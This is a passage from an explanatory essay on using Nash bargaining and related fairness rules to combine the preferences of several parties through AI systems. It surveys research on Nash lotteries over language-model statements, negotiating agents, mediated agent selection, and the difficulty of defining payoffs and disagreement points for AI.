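Blair and Larson prove that this lottery is in the "ex-ante core". A lottery is in the core if no group of parties could make one of its members better off, and none worse off, by leaving with its share of the probability. Half the parties, for example, would control what happens half the time and get nothing otherwise. In the example, the solar party could leave and get half of 0.49, or 0.245. That is less than the 0.29 it gets from the Nash lottery but more than the 0.20 it gets from "go nuclear", so "go nuclear", the outcome with the highest sum, is not in the core.

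The guarantee holds because moving a little probability from the Nash lottery to any other lottery can't raise the sum of the logarithms of the parties' payoffs. So if we divide each party's payoff from the other lottery by its payoff from the Nash lottery, the ratios add up to at most *n*, the number of parties. For a group of *m* parties to gain by leaving, each member would need a ratio of at least *n*/*m*, and at least one would need a higher ratio. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than *n*, so no group can gain by leaving.

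Blair and Larson checked the guarantee on small artificial trees of tokens. No group could gain by leaving the Nash lottery, but the outcome with the highest sum became much easier to improve on as the parties' preferences grew more extreme. Real text allows far too many possible statements to list. The system can use a shorter list, but the guarantee then covers only that list, and leaving out a good compromise can make the result worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

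The main test on real opinions used a different rule, so it doesn't show how well Nash welfare works on real text. The test searched for the single statement that was best for the party that liked it least, and measured how unexpected that statement was to this party's model. The average score was 2.87 (lower is better), compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for statements from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and refines them through critiques and voting. The search scored better partly because it optimised the same measure that the test used. The Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different language model.

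### Agents that negotiate

In the examples so far, a computer calculated the outcome. AI agents can also negotiate with each other, but then no rule guarantees the result. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran 600 three-round debates between two agents about how a hospital should divide scarce resources, such as three intensive care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent received documents on an ethical theory and instructions to follow it. The other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need.

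When the first agent followed John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off, its final allocation met 59% of the needs of the patient who got least, while the biased agent's met only 6%. When the opponent was unbiased, the first agent's allocation met 67% and the opponent's met 37%. Chaki and colleagues argue that the agents corrected each other and that fairness emerged from the debate. But each agent submitted its own final allocation and the two remained far apart, so a hospital would still have needed a rule to combine them.

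People who negotiate often accept an early deal when a better one for both sides is available, and AI systems that learn from their records tend to do the same. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) aims to correct this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it, in a series of steps, into a pair of payoffs, one for each side. During the last steps, the system pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from anything below the disagreement payoffs.

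The next table shows the product of gains as a share of the largest possible product.

| Data | Without the push | With the push |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial bargaining problems | 24% | 99% |
| People dividing campsite supplies | 6% | 54% |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 67% | 89% |

The measure multiplies the two sides' gains, so 54% is better than it may look. If both sides fall short by the same proportion, each gets about 74% of its gain under the Nash rule. The push also removed every outcome that would have left someone worse off than disagreement. But the system produces only payoffs, so somebody still has to find a division of the food, water and firewood that yields them.

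### Choosing which agents to send

The owners of negotiating agents also adapt to each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study the stage before the talks, when each owner chooses an agent. In one example, two companies each choose an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second buys the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both used the expensive model without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

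A platform can raise the total by banning the tool. Both companies then choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85, for a total of 8.47, the largest available. But the second company is slightly worse off than before the ban, so the Nash rule excludes this outcome if the original equilibrium is the fallback. Without lotteries, both companies do better than the fallback only when they use the expensive models without the tool, even though the total is then only 8.14.

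Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data on language models that bargained by alternating offers. Each owner could choose from 13 models. Limiting both owners to certain models from one provider raised the sum of their payoffs in equilibrium by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving discounts to owners when both followed the advice, raised it by about 30%. The discounts cost about 10% of the original total. The method doesn't depend on these particular models, which are now old.

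The two mediators aimed for a high sum of payoffs. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could maximise the product instead, after adjusting the payoffs so that none is negative. That adjustment would affect the result, because choosing each owner's zero point amounts to choosing its disagreement payoff.

### Which compromise people prefer

If AI systems are to find compromises for people, it helps to know which ones people accept. In the health survey described earlier, Moore and colleagues looked at cases where one proposal had the largest product and another had the largest sum. When participants saw only numbers, 54% of their answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product, even when the chart was a bar chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

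The answers based only on numbers were not very reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers matched it, compared with 33% for random guessing. With charts, 64% to 76% matched, so those results are better evidence of what people think. All the participants were adults in the United States.

Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to language models. GPT-4, the strongest they tested, chose the product's answer even more often than people did. But in the simpler set of problems, it mostly did no better than chance when the two rules agreed, which suggests that it wasn't applying either. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

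The choice between the rules may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral and social judgments. The rules gave different results in about 1.5% of the cases in the largest collection and in at most 1% in the other two.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose the Nash product as an ideal for AI systems whose decisions affect several people. Working out the ideal agreement often takes too much computation, so a system would usually follow simple rules and simulate a negotiation only when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. One of their test cases is whether an AI agent should open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. On 120 hard cases like this, models that simulated a bargain were almost always right, and models that followed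 rules did much worse. But the researchers chose the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone involved, which is also what the simulated bargain was meant to find.

Their formula for choosing between methods subtracts each method's cost from the expected Nash product, so the choice is no longer scale-invariant. Stating one person's gains in cents instead of dollars makes the product a hundred times larger but leaves the cost unchanged, which may make a high-cost simulation seem worthwhile.

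### Whether an AI system has stable payoffs

The Nash rule needs a payoff for each agent, but a language model may have no consistent preferences from which to derive one. In the hospital debates, Chaki and colleagues scored allocations by how well they met patients' needs, weighted by each patient's chance of survival. Agents told to do well on this measure scored 5.17, while agents told to give priority to disadvantaged patients scored 5.54. An agent's stated objective therefore does not reliably predict what its choices will achieve.

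The best reply is that the rule doesn't require an AI system to want anything. In Nash-MTL, developers specify how to measure error on each task. In Blair and Larson's method, the probabilities are exact once the model and the prompt are fixed. The decision maker can apply the rule to these numbers regardless of what the system would do on its own. This reply works only when the decision maker calculates the outcome, because if the agents do the bargaining, the result depends on how they actually behave.

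### Whether anyone can measure them

Even a precise number may be a poor measure of what somebody wants. Blair and Larson compared a language model's probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. Each person had written an opinion, which the researchers put in the prompt. The correlation was fairly low, though it rose when the prompt contained more of the person's opinion.

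Because the Nash lottery is scale-invariant, it stays the same if one party's model gives every statement a tenth of the probability it should. But scale invariance doesn't correct errors that affect some statements more than others. For example, multiplying token probabilities penalizes long statements for every party. Ten extra tokens with a probability of 50% each cut every party's payoff by a factor of about 1,000, even if they add a qualification that all the parties want.

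Errors also matter more for parties that gain little. Overstating a gain by one point raises its logarithm by 0.02 if the true gain is 50, and by 0.41 if it is 2. A decision maker with limited time should therefore check the smallest gains first.

### What disagreement means for an AI system

An AI system doesn't seem to lose anything when its proposal is rejected, so it is hard to see what its disagreement payoff could be. A department, by contrast, may lose part of its budget if it fails to reach a deal.

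One reply is that a disagreement payoff is only the score that the fallback action gets on the system's objective, so it doesn't have to be a loss that the system suffers. In Nash-MTL, the fallback is to leave the model unchanged, which gives every task an improvement of exactly 0. In the energy example, suppose the fallback is to publish "wait and see", which is worth 0.10 to each party. If the diverse portfolio is still missing from the list, the probability of the solar statement rises from 31% to 37%. This calculation doesn't require either party's language model to care which statement appears. Where there is no real fallback, however, somebody has to invent one, and the choice is as open to dispute as it is for moral theories.

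Levine and colleagues' approach suggests another reply, which is to count the gains of the people affected instead of the AI system's. These people can be better or worse off without an agreement. Similarly, if an AI agent negotiates for a company, the agent's disagreement payoff can be the value of the company's next-best offer.

These replies give the number a meaning, but they don't explain why an AI system's objective should have a veto. A doctor who consults two drug companies' systems has no reason to reject a treatment because one of the companies would do better if the patient got no treatment. Developers who train a model for several tasks have a better reason to give each task a veto, because they chose the tasks and want the model to do all of them well, but even they may sometimes prefer to accept a loss on one task. In the example with two gradients, the plain average made the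 second task worse by 0.42 but improved the first by 9.96. If a point is worth the same on both tasks, the average's total gain is 9.54, compared with 5.50 from Nash-MTL.
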